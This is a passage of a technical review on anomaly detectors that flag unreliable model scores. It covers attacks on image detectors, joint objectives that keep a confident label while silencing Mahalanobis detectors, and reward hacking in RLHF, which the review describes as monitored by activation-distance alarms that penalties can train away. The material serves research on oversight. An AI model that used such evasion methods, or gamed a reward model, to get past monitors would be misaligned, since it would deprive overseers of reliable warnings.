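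On a set of measurements from electric motors, PostNet seemed to resist large changes better than small ones. When Kopetzki and colleagues altered the unfamiliar measurements, PostNet's result fell from 74.5% to 32.1% with changes of length 0.5, but rose to 99.4% with changes of length 4.0. They suggest that PostNet's density-based approach explains its better results at large changes. But a search allowed changes of up to 4.0 can also return the smaller ones, so the best attack at 4.0 is at least as strong as the best attack at 0.5. The 99.4% must therefore come from a search that overshot or got stuck. Being hard to search against may still be useful in practice, because a real optimiser can get stuck too, but it is no evidence that the detector is safe against changes of up to that length.

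### Large pretrained networks

By 2021, large networks pretrained on millions of images had made detectors much more accurate. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, these detectors reached an AUROC of about 98%, compared with about 96% for people. One could reasonably hope that activations that separated the two datasets this well would also be harder to manipulate.

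Fort tested the idea on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and altered only the unfamiliar images. His attack was simple, using 30 gradient-sign steps of an arbitrarily chosen size on 128 images.

| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% |

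The sample of 128 is small, but it gives an AUROC near 41% a standard error of at most about 4 percentage points, far less than the 57-point fall. The attack also probably understates the detector's weakness, because Fort ran it without a limit on the size of the change and recorded the detector's value when each image had changed by 1/255. A search designed for that limit could change every pixel by the full 1/255.

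The relative distance held up much better here, even though it doesn't change along some directions in activation space. An activation could move along those directions without being flagged, but Fort never tried to raise a score along them. The advantage also depended on the data. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, detection performance fell from 97.19% to 43.22% with the relative distance and from 99.40% to 34.47% with the plain distance. House numbers look nothing like CIFAR-100, and they were the easier case for the plain distance without an attack but the harder one under attack.

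Fort also attacked a detector built on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector compares the image's best match among familiar class names with its best match among unfamiliar ones. The attack lowered the detector's AUROC from 94.68% to below 10%, the worst result of all.

Combining detectors made them more robust. Fort averaged the values from two networks and let the attack target the average with full information about the combination. Under attack, the plain distance reached 56% and 55% on the two networks separately and 69% on the average. The relative distance reached 70% and 69% separately and 79% on the average. A single change to the image had to work on both networks, and a change that works well on one probably has less effect on the other. The combined detector still scored far below the 98% it reached without an attack.

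The headline figures depend partly on the size of the image the attack alters. CIFAR images have 32 × 32 pixels, but the network takes 384 × 384, so Fort enlarged each image first and let the attack alter the enlarged version. The attack could therefore change 442,368 values instead of 3,072. When it had to alter the small image before it was enlarged, the plain distance fell only to 93.11% and the relative distance to 90.13%.

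Most of the collapse therefore came from fine detail that no enlarged CIFAR image contains. A search at full size can use every change available at the small size and many others. The full-size result is the relevant one for a system that takes detailed photographs, since real inputs can contain such detail. A large pretrained network may be considerably harder to steer if its inputs are first reduced to a low resolution. Low resolution does not always protect a detector, though. Chen and colleagues worked at 32 × 32 throughout, with a smaller network and changes in both directions, and their attack lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 32.5%.

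### Attacks that ignore the detector

In other experiments, researchers attack the classifier and then check whether the detector flags the resulting inputs. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers often use the word "robust" for both kinds of test. It tests 16 detectors against four attacks on the classifier alone. In this report's terms, the attacker is an oblivious optimiser, although it aims for a wrong answer rather than the highest possible score.

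One test attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Against projected gradient descent, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC of about 5% or less, meaning they almost always ranked the altered photographs as more familiar than the clean ones. Against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary between classes, all 16 scored between 49% and 65%. Detectors that depend on the logits should behave this way, since only projected gradient descent keeps raising the wrong logit after the classifier has changed its answer.

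Only the two Mahalanobis detectors, plain and relative, caught the projected-gradient attack, each with an AUROC above 95%. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' use of the covariance. The plain detector's bounded region probably matters too, because an attack that keeps moving the activations eventually takes them outside it. Neither detector worked well against DeepFool, which doesn't move them that far.

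The size of the pixel changes may explain why earlier papers disagree about the same detector. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues detected four attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier with an AUROC of 92% or more, but they allowed considerably larger changes than 1/255 and had trained the layer weights on images altered by the same attack. Chen and colleagues attacked the classifier at 1/255. Their Mahalanobis detector flagged 7.1% of the altered photographs on CIFAR-10 and 4.3% on CIFAR-100, close to the 5% of clean photographs that its threshold was set to flag.

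Chen and colleagues regard this as the correct verdict. A photograph of a dog with an invisible change to its pixels still shows a dog, so the photograph is still familiar and the classifier is what needs fixing. Kopetzki and colleagues likewise argue that a model should classify such an image correctly instead of flagging it. This is a reasonable definition of familiarity, but it creates a problem for anyone who uses the detector to check whether a concept score is reliable. The score can be badly wrong on an input that belongs to the familiar data, and a detector that works as intended will accept that input.

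### Undefended detectors in 2026

The most recent results are in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026), which tests existing detectors as baselines for a new defence that adds random noise to the input. The paper uses 40-step attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier and, like Kopetzki and colleagues, reports attacks that make unfamiliar images look familiar separately from attacks that do the reverse. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 under the first kind of attack, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets.

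| Detector | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| Energy | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| ODIN | 52.6% | 25.9% | 5.6% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |

ODIN slightly perturbs the input, softens the class probabilities, and uses the highest one as its score. The newest of the four, fDBD, estimates how far an activation lies from the boundaries between classes, assuming that unfamiliar inputs lie closer to them. Its performance fell the least, but at a perturbation size of 8/255 it still missed 99.6% of the altered images at a 5% false positive rate. The other three missed practically all of them.

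Stoica and colleagues show that detectors published between 2017 and 2024 share the weakness that Chen and colleagues found in 2020, and that improvements in ordinary detection have not removed it. They didn't test the Mahalanobis distance, so their results can't show whether it has fared any better since Fort's experiments.

All of these successful attacks used gradients from the network and the detector. They are weaker evidence of what an optimiser could do if it can only submit inputs and observe verdicts, or if its inputs are text.

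### The verdict and the score

Whether a steered verdict also implies a raised score depends on the detector. The two are linked for the energy detector because the energy is never lower than minus the largest logit minus $\log K$. In a ten-class network, bringing an image's energy down to -10 therefore guarantees that some logit is at least 7.7, so an attack on the detector also attacks the classifier's confidence. However, the search settles on whichever class is easiest to raise, which may not be the concept anyone wanted to maximise.

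Making an input pass a Mahalanobis detector can undo its gain in score. Suppose an exploit in 512 dimensions has a squared distance of 1,000 and a linear score 10 standard deviations above the mean, and the detector's threshold is a squared distance of 566. Shrinking the whole deviation until the exploit passes also reduces the score to about 7.5 standard deviations. To keep the score at 10, an optimiser must preserve the 100 units of squared distance along the concept direction and cut the other 900 to 466. Activation space contains points that meet both conditions, but the attacks on the Mahalanobis distance described above did not optimise for them. Lee and colleagues' garbage images ended up in the target class, but searching for the class mean leads to a score that is ordinary for that class.

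Working through pixels adds a further restriction, because a single change of limited size has to both raise the concept score and lower the detector's value. For small changes of a fixed total length, if the pixel direction that raises the score is perpendicular to the one that lowers the detector's value, a change halfway between them achieves about 71% of each effect. If the two directions are nearly opposite, hardly any change achieves both. Chen, Kopetzki, Fort, Stoica and their colleagues did not measure this angle, and none of their attacks on a detector held a chosen concept score high while lowering the detector's value.

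## Experiments that hold the concept score and silence the detector

An optimiser that has to keep a concept score high and also pass a detector needs one input that does both. The simplest way to search for such an input is to add the two aims together:

$$\min_{x'} \; \ell(x') + \lambda\, d(x')$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss that is small when the network gives the chosen class a high score, and $\lambda\, d(x')$ is the usual penalty on unfamiliarity.

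### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that maximised a classifier's confidence, with no term for a detector. Their method needed only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. It kept the best image so far for each class, mutated one at random, and substituted the mutant in every class where it scored higher. Within 50 generations, every run on a handwritten-digit classifier produced images that look nothing like digits but that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

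AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, was harder to fool. Images built from regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 classes, while images whose pixels varied independently reached 22%. Many of the patterned images contained only one or two features of the target class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

Their leading explanation was that a classifier divides the whole input space, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the region that class's training examples occupy. They suggested that a model of the input density $p(x)$ might identify fooling images as improbable, but the density models of the time couldn't handle ImageNet.

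"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" reports retraining the classifiers with the fooling images as an extra class. On ImageNet, this cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. On MNIST digits, the search still found images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining.

### Carlini and Wagner's joint objective

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the density idea in activation space, along with nine other detection methods. The density detector places a kernel estimate on the last hidden layer's activations, using the training images of the predicted class, and flags an image whose density is too low. The attack looks for the smallest change to an image $x$ that makes the classifier choose a target class $t$ and also satisfies the detector:

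$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big)$$

$$\ell(x') = \max\!\big(\max_{i \ne t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\, -\kappa\big), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\!\big(-\log p(x') - \eta,\, 0\big)$$

The first loss stops falling once the target logit $f_t$ exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$. The second loss, $\ell_2$, reaches zero once the image's density exceeds that of half the training images, which is stricter than passing a threshold with a 5% false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner first solved the problem without $\ell_2$, then used gradient descent on the full objective so that the detector would no longer flag the image.

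The attack worked on handwritten digits, but the average size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin noticing it. Attacks were equally successful, with changes of the same size, when the attacker lacked the detector's own data and used a density estimate from a separate 5% of the training images.

On CIFAR-10, the attack did not need to evade the detector, because even when it ignored the detector, the altered image had a higher density than the original photograph in 80% of cases.

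### Unrecognisable images that keep their label

Carlini and Wagner kept the image close to a real photograph. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, required the opposite. The search starts from a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and lowers the loss on that same label. Whenever the image comes closer to the photograph than a minimum distance $r$, the search pushes it back out:

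$$\min_{x'} \; \ell(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \ge r$$

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, with distances from 1 to 16. Changing every colour value by 29% of its range gives a distance of 16. Even at that distance, the classifier kept the original label with close to 100% confidence.

Five people tried to name the objects. They were right 85% of the time on the untouched photographs, 63% at a distance of 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16. At 16, they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Each altered condition had only 12 to 23 judgements, so the percentages are rough, but the fall is much too large to be sampling error.

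The images may still contain a trace of the class. At a distance of 16, a separately trained VGG-11 network gave the original label to 48.5% of them, compared with 14.5% of photographs altered by the same amount of random noise. The classifier's near-certainty is still badly misplaced if the score is meant to find pictures people would recognise.

Borji set each detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate on clean photographs that were not used to fit the detector. The energy score and the highest class probability flagged 0% of the altered images at every distance. A Mahalanobis detector on the last hidden layer flagged 100%, compared with 70% of ordinary house numbers.

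This result is less impressive for the Mahalanobis distance than it looks, because the detector also flagged every image at a distance of 1, where people still named 88% of the objects. It therefore can't have been responding to the object becoming unrecognisable. Sixty steps of lowering the loss had probably moved the activations well beyond those of clean photographs, whether or not the picture remained legible.

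### Adding the distance to the objective

Borji then added $\lambda\, d(x')$ to the loss, where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, and kept the images at a distance of about 12 from the original photographs. At that distance, the five participants had recognised 9% of the objects.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Original label kept | Flagged by Mahalanobis | Flagged by highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
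| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 0% | 1% |

A penalty weight of 0.001 removed every flag and changed no labels. The weight doesn't need careful tuning, since anything from 0.001 to 0.02 worked at least 99% of the time. Above that, the distance term begins to outweigh the classification term. At a weight of 1, the classifier kept the original label about as often as random guessing among ten classes would.

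Borji fitted a second Mahalanobis detector to separate data and did not use it in the search. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 0% at the same weights. Both detectors use the same classifier's activations and the same formula, so their means and covariances are probably very similar. Keeping these values secret therefore gives little protection if the optimiser can compute the activations and fit a substitute detector.

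### Other detectors and other networks

When Borji penalised the distance at only one layer, with a weight of 0.01, the Mahalanobis detector at an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images. When he penalised the distances at both layers, detection fell to 0% at both, and every image still kept its label.

A detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class at first seemed to resist the attack, flagging 100% of the images at every penalty weight, but its threshold was miscalibrated. Borji had set the threshold on the same photographs used to fit the covariances, and new photographs lie further from a fitted Gaussian than the ones it was fitted to. As a result, the detector wrongly flagged 77% of clean photographs it had not been fitted to. After Borji corrected the threshold, it flagged 95% of the images from the plain search and none from the search with the penalty, even when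 the penalty used only the shared-covariance distance.

A nearest-neighbour detector that compares the directions of activations (cosine similarity) flagged 0% of the altered images, even without a penalty. Borji notes that these images kept a high cosine similarity to training activations.

The Mahalanobis detector's early success also depended on the network. Without any attempt at evasion, it flagged only 1% of the images on a small vision transformer trained from scratch at a distance of 1, 43% at about 12 and 50% at 16. A weight of 0.001 reduced the 43% to 0% and kept every label. The choice of weight mattered more on the transformer, however. At 0.02, the transformer kept 66% of its labels, whereas ResNet-18 had kept 99%.

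Adversarial training didn't prevent the evasion either. Borji repeated the attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which classified 45% of images correctly under a conventional small-change attack, compared with 0% for the undefended version. With a weight of 0.001, detection again fell from 100% to 0% and every label stayed the same.

The image sets were small, with 200 photographs per network in the transformer tests. A detector that flags none of 200 images could still have a true detection rate as high as about 1.5%, but that would be too low for the detector to be useful. The narrow range of data is a greater concern. Borji found the same split between detectors on ten classes of ImageNet photographs for the plain search, but the evasion results are for CIFAR-10.

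Gursoy and Mansard's joint attack on their combined detector partly fills the gap, since it used full ImageNet classifiers. At the best weighting, it changed the classifier's answer on at least 99.7% of the photographs that the classifier had got right, so nearly all the attack's failures were images that the detector caught. But the attack pushed images away from the correct class rather than keeping the score of a chosen class high.

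A second classifier might catch some of these images if the optimiser has access only to the first. At a distance of 12, VGG-11 assigned the same label to only half of the images made for ResNet-18, and the transformer did so for a quarter. The check may be less useful if the optimiser has access to all the networks. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to maximise the average confidence of three networks, they still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

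### Where evasion costs more

Some joint attacks have been harder to carry out. In *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020) changed the classifier's training instead of the detector. Their loss trains the network to produce activations that form one round Gaussian cluster per class, with the centres roughly equally far apart. They then added a kernel density detector and ran Carlini and Wagner's joint attack.

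| CIFAR-10 classifier | Attack success | Average size of the change | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 1.26 | 53.8% |
| Gaussian training | 70.1% | 7.82 | 84.3% |

The Gaussian training made the attack fail more often and require changes about six times as large. An attack counted as successful if it reached the target class with a density above the training median. On handwritten digits, the success rate fell from 98.8% to 68.1%, so most attacks still succeeded.

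The AUROC of 84.3% is hard to reconcile with that definition. If 70.1% of the attacked images have a higher density than the median training image, and clean test images resemble training images, the AUROC should be no higher than about 65%. The two figures may describe different sets of images. The success rate is the safer measure of what an optimiser can do.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports an even sharper trade-off between evading the detector and changing the classifier's answer. The detector checks whether that answer stays the same under six mild changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur, rather than measuring distance in activation space. With a pixel budget of 4/255, an attack that ignored the detector changed the classifier's answer 98% of the time. Adding a strong penalty for instability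 reduced the detector's AUROC from 81% to 9%, but the attack then changed only 6% of the answers. Most of the "evading" images were photographs that the classifier still got right and classified more stably than before.

This detector conflicts directly with an attack that barely crosses the boundary between two classes, because a small rotation can move the image back across. Maximising a concept score moves the input deeper into the class, where the answer may well be stable, so the same conflict need not arise. Kalita and Singh also tested only one joint objective, with 20 steps.

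A detector can look much stronger than it is when the attack optimises a poor objective. Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that measures disagreement between copies of a network, each made by randomly dropping units. After their first attack, the detector still flagged 60% of the altered images. They found that the two terms in the attack's loss differed too much in scale for any weighting to work. An attack with a new loss, averaged over many fixed copies, succeeded 98% of the time.

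Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe an attack that avoids the weighted sum. Each step optimises either the classifier's loss or the detector's value, after removing the part of the gradient that would disturb the other. The attack reduced the accuracy of four published defences to 0%, with none of the attacked images detected. Nobody appears to have run it against Wan and colleagues' classifier, so the 70.1% is best read as the result of one attack.

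### Comparison with the formulas

The energy detector flagged fewer altered images (0%) than clean ones (5%), as the derivative of the energy implies. Lowering the loss on a label tends to raise its logit, and a higher logit means lower energy. *CORE* (2026) describes the same weakness in all detectors based on logits. The logits depend only on the part of the activation that lines up with the classifier's weights, so an input with confident logits passes regardless of the rest of its activation.

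The cosine detector's failure is also consistent with the algebra. Like Mahalanobis++, cosine similarity ignores an activation's length, so lengthening the activation doesn't change its score. Ordinary nearest-neighbour distance would penalise the added length, but Borji didn't test that detector.

For the Mahalanobis detector, the $\sqrt{t}$ formula allows activations inside the boundary to have very high scores, but it doesn't show that any input produces them. Borji's images show that real inputs with no recognisable object can pass the detector and get a confident label. Their activations may not have been anywhere near the formula's optimum, though, because images that merely matched the activations of ordinary photographs would also pass with a confident label.

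The experiment can't settle this because it measured confidence, which saturates. In a ten-class network, a logit 10 units above all the others gives a confidence of 99.96%, and a lead of 20 units gives almost the same confidence. Borji kept the score high but did not push it beyond its normal range and measure how far it went.

Saturation also helps explain why such a small penalty was enough. The classification loss falls at a rate of $1 - p_y$ per unit of the correct logit, where $p_y$ is the probability of the label. At 99.9% confidence, another unit of logit therefore lowers the loss by at most 0.001, so even a penalty of 0.001 per unit of distance is enough to favour moving back inside the boundary.

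An optimiser that maximises a linear score has no such reason to stop. Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the score among familiar activations, and let $g$ be the distance moved in the best direction, in standard deviations. With a penalty on the squared Mahalanobis distance, the search solves

$$\max_g \; \sigma_s\, g - \lambda g^2, \qquad g^* = \frac{\sigma_s}{2\lambda}$$

If $\sigma_s = 1$, a weight of 0.001 displaces the activation by 500 standard deviations, which a detector with the 512-dimensional threshold of 566 on squared distance would flag. The activation passes only once the weight reaches about 0.021, and its score is then still 23.8 standard deviations above the mean, provided that some input can produce the activation.

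## Detectors facing ordinary training and search

Borji, Carlini and Wagner, and others designed joint attacks to fool a network. Training algorithms are not designed for this, but many also maximise a learned score, and the outputs they converge on can exploit its errors in the same way. They usually have less control over the activations than an attack on pixels does. Reinforcement learning can change the activations only through the text that a language model writes or the way a simulated robot moves.

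### A reward model with a bottleneck

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a language model to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then train it to score highly on a reward model $r$, which predicts that people prefer answer $x$ to answer $x'$ with probability $\sigma(r(x) - r(x'))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The answers usually improve at first, but reward hacking tends to appear later, when the reward keeps rising while the answers get longer, more repetitive or needlessly cautious.

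Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, redesigned the reward model so that such answers would stand out. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a vector $z$ of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network computes the reward from $z$ alone. For a preferred answer $x^w$ and a rejected answer $x^l$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x^w) - r(x^l)\big) + \beta \sum_{x \in \{x^w,\, x^l\}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

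The encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number in $z$, which define the distribution $p(z \mid x)$. The KL term measures how far that distribution is from a standard Gaussian. Keeping information about the answer in $z$ increases this term, so training tends to discard whatever doesn't help predict people's preferences. This compression is called an information bottleneck.

The bottleneck made little difference to accuracy on familiar preference data but improved it on unfamiliar data. With Llama2-7B as the base model, accuracy on one familiar test set was 73.7% with the bottleneck and 73.6% for an ordinary reward model. On RewardBench, an unfamiliar benchmark, the bottleneck raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%.

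### Reward hacking as an outlier

Miao and colleagues then built a Mahalanobis detector on $z$. They fitted one mean and one covariance matrix to answers from the fine-tuned language model before reinforcement learning, and measured how far later answers lay from the earlier ones.

The researchers asked GPT-4 to label an answer as hacked if it badly repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In plots covering four language models and 15 datasets, the hacked answers lay much further out than the rest, while the other answers written after reinforcement learning overlapped with those written before it. In a comparison on one dataset, plain Euclidean distance and cosine distance didn't separate the groups clearly.

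In one comparison, Llama2-7B was trained against an ordinary reward model, and InfoRM was used only to examine the answers. Many of these answers were outliers. The training used neither the detector nor the network that supplied its activations.

The detector can also serve as an alarm during training. If the activations before reinforcement learning are Gaussian, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to calculate the probability that a new answer would lie so far out by chance. Miao and colleagues flag answers with a probability below 1% and track the flagged share as training proceeds. With an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low at first, then rose sharply. Using the alarm to decide when to stop training improved the final model on both datasets tested. It also worked better than the usual remedy, a KL penalty on changes to the language model's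 output probabilities.

If training stops when the detector raises an alarm, the detector helps select the final model. This selection is weak, though, because it only determines where a single training run ends and doesn't steer the run towards answers that the detector misses.

### What the alarm depends on

Miao and colleagues also plotted the activations of an ordinary reward model. These were more scattered, and GPT-4 had not labelled some of the outliers as hacked, so outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking. They conclude that their alarm works only with InfoRM's compressed vector. Engineers who fit a Mahalanobis detector to an existing reward model therefore have little reason to expect the same result.

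The bottleneck probably helps because its KL term pulls $z$ towards a Gaussian, the shape that the detector assumes. Wan and colleagues similarly trained an image classifier to form Gaussian clusters in its activations, which made a density detector harder to evade. But compression limits what the detector can measure. If people can't tell a false answer from a true one, the preference data don't train InfoRM to represent the difference, and both answers may get similar vectors, rewards and distances. GPT-4's three criteria don't cover truth either. The link between hacking and outliers has therefore been shown for conspicuous failures but not for convincing falsehoods.

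The alarm may also flag more than the intended 1% of the original model's answers. The activations weren't Gaussian enough for the chi-squared test, so Miao and colleagues kept only samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid to make them fit approximately. If, for example, 8% of the original model's answers fall outside the ellipsoid, filtering removes them from the sample, but the model will still produce such answers. An alarm with its threshold at the edge of the ellipsoid will then flag about 8% of the model's output instead of 1%. The researchers also transformed $z$, partly to make hacked answers easier to distinguish.

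Engineers could avoid the calibration problem by setting the threshold on fresh, unfiltered answers from the original model. The sharp rise during training is still informative because a badly set threshold would cause false alarms from the start and would not by itself explain a later jump.

The reward can also rise a lot while the flagged share stays low. With 128 Gaussian coordinates, the 1% threshold on the squared distance is about 168. By the $\sqrt{t}$ formula, an optimiser with full control of $z$ could raise a linear reward by 13 standard deviations without being flagged. If the other coordinates kept their usual variation, it could still raise the reward by about 6.3 standard deviations. These numbers are only a rough guide, because InfoRM's reward isn't linear in $z$ and a language model can't choose $z$ directly.

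The detector's reference answers also come from a model trained on different data from the reward model. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned their language models on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, but trained the reward models on preference data from Anthropic. The detector measures distance from the fine-tuned model's answers, so it shows how far the language model has moved from its starting point. It doesn't directly show whether an answer lies within the range of the reward model's training data. Some of the starting answers may already have been outside that range, and some later answers may have moved further into it.

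### The distance as a penalty

Miao and colleagues next put the detector into the training objective. The language model, or policy, $\pi$ now maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x) - \gamma\, D(x) \,\big]$$

where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance and $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of a model trained on InfoRM's reward without the penalty, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the model with the penalty won and lost. The rest were ties.

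| Language model | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 28.6 / 27.6 | 41.3 / 18.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 30.7 / 23.5 | 45.4 / 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 36.4 / 18.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 25.7 / 21.8 | 42.2 / 17.1 |

The penalty helped in all 16 comparisons. On Anthropic-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose prompts concern safety, wins exceeded losses by about 22 percentage points on average. On the other two datasets, the margin was about 6 points. This pattern suggests that the penalty reduced hacking, because without it some hacking had remained on the safety prompts and none was apparent on the others. When the researchers reduced the share of safety prompts in training, which lowers the risk of hacking, the margin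 on Anthropic-Harmless was only about 9 points.

The bottleneck accounts for more of the total improvement than the distance penalty does. On Anthropic-Harmless with Llama2-7B, InfoRM without the distance penalty already beat an ordinary reward model by 63.6% to 7.6%. However, the distance penalty changed the outcome against a stronger baseline, an ordinary reward model combined with the KL penalty. On the same dataset with Llama3-8B, InfoRM alone narrowly lost to this baseline, by 25.1% to 27.3%, but won by 42.1% to 18.8% with the distance penalty.

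Miao and colleagues also cite the low share of outliers in the penalised runs as evidence that hacking had stopped. This is weak evidence because the penalty trains the model to reduce the distance directly, which would tend to lower the outlier count even if the answers were no better. In Borji's experiment, penalising the distance removed every flag from images that people still couldn't recognise. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) notes that training language models to evade activation-based detectors has likewise made those detectors less effective.

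The same problem affects the choice of $\gamma$. Miao and colleagues recommend using the alarm to set it, and found that the outlier share rose late in training when $\gamma$ was below 0.1 but stayed low at 0.1 or above. A heavier penalty should keep the share low whether or not the answers improve. The better reason for choosing 0.1 is that the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked there.

The evidence for the penalty therefore depends on GPT-4's judgements. These are separate from the distance, but GPT-4 also labelled the hacked answers, so a flaw it misses could go undetected in both the judgements and the labels. A preference for long answers would not explain the results, because the penalty made the answers shorter.

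### How firmly the penalty holds

Miao and colleagues justify the penalty as a form of pessimism. Suppose that the true reward is linear, $\theta \cdot z$, with $z$ centred on zero. Suppose also that the preference data confine the true weights $\theta$ to an ellipsoid around the estimate $\hat\theta$, so that $(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta - \hat\theta) \le B$. The lowest reward compatible with the data is then

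$$\min_\theta\; \theta \cdot z = \hat\theta \cdot z - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}$$

which is the estimated reward minus a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. The derivation resembles that of the $\sqrt{t}$ formula, except that the weights vary and the activation stays fixed.

The proof assumes that the answers in the preference data come from the same distribution as the fine-tuned model's answers, but in these experiments they came from a different source. The proof also treats the preferred and rejected answers as independent, which is doubtful for two answers to the same prompt. The result is a reasonable motivation for the penalty, but it doesn't guarantee a lower bound on the true reward here.

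A further weakness is that the penalty uses the distance rather than its square. As before, let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of a linear reward and $g$ the number of standard deviations moved in the best direction, and let $R$ be the squared distance due to the other coordinates. The optimiser then solves

$$\max_g\; \sigma_s\, g - \gamma \sqrt{g^2 + R}$$

Each further standard deviation of movement adds at most $\gamma$ to the penalty, however large $g$ becomes. If $\sigma_s$ is greater than $\gamma$, the objective therefore has no maximum, unlike one that penalises the squared distance.

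With $\gamma = 0.1$, the condition for a runaway reward is probably easy to meet. A reward difference of 0.1 means a predicted preference of only 52.5% to 47.5%, and a useful reward model separates answers by more than that. Unless the training code rescales the two terms, the penalty alone would not have stopped a linear reward from rising.

Yet the penalised runs went well. This may be because the hacked answers had moved a long way in directions that added little reward, so even a small penalty per unit of distance outweighed the gain. InfoRM's non-linear reward may also have helped, as may the short training, which made only one pass through the prompts. These runs don't show that the penalty would withstand a longer or more capable search, which might find directions that give more reward per unit of distance.

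### Opponents that win by acting strangely

Games provide another case in which a density model detected the effects of training that had no access to the model. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues (2020) studied contests between simulated robots. They fixed the network of a "victim" that had learned to play against versions of itself, then used reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat it. The opponent was adversarial by design, but its training was ordinary in that it could only move its own body and collect rewards, and could not directly alter the victim's observations.

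The trained opponents won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. Their body positions disrupted the victim's play, and the tactic failed when Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the victim. Victims were also much more vulnerable in games between humanoid robots than in games between "ants", where the victim has fewer dimensions to observe.

AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that a victim playing a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, would have been safe. Self-play training only approximates one. The victim's skill is therefore well tested against familiar opponents but may fail against one found by search, much as a concept score may fail on inputs found by search.

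Gleave and colleagues fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussians to the victim's activations from 20,000 timesteps of play against a normal opponent. The activations produced by adversarial opponents had a lower likelihood under this mixture and were typically more widely dispersed.

This result is encouraging for density detectors against an oblivious optimiser. But it compares average likelihoods over many timesteps, and a working detector would need a threshold with an acceptable rate of false alarms. It is also unclear what the victim should do when the detector flags something, because a robot in the middle of a contest can't stop and wait for a human.

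### Policies that exploit a learned simulator

Few studies test the same detector on both ordinary unfamiliar data and data produced by an optimiser. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) does so for simulated robots that learn from a fixed set of recordings. An ensemble of networks learns from the recordings to predict the next state and reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy entirely on these predictions. The policy can learn to seek out states where the ensemble wrongly predicts high rewards.

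Designers usually counter this by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward. Lu and colleagues compared six such penalties, most of them based on disagreement within the ensemble. Like the detectors in the earlier experiments, these penalties are meant to mark inputs on which a learned score is unreliable. But none of them measures distance in activation space, so the study is only indirect evidence about those detectors.

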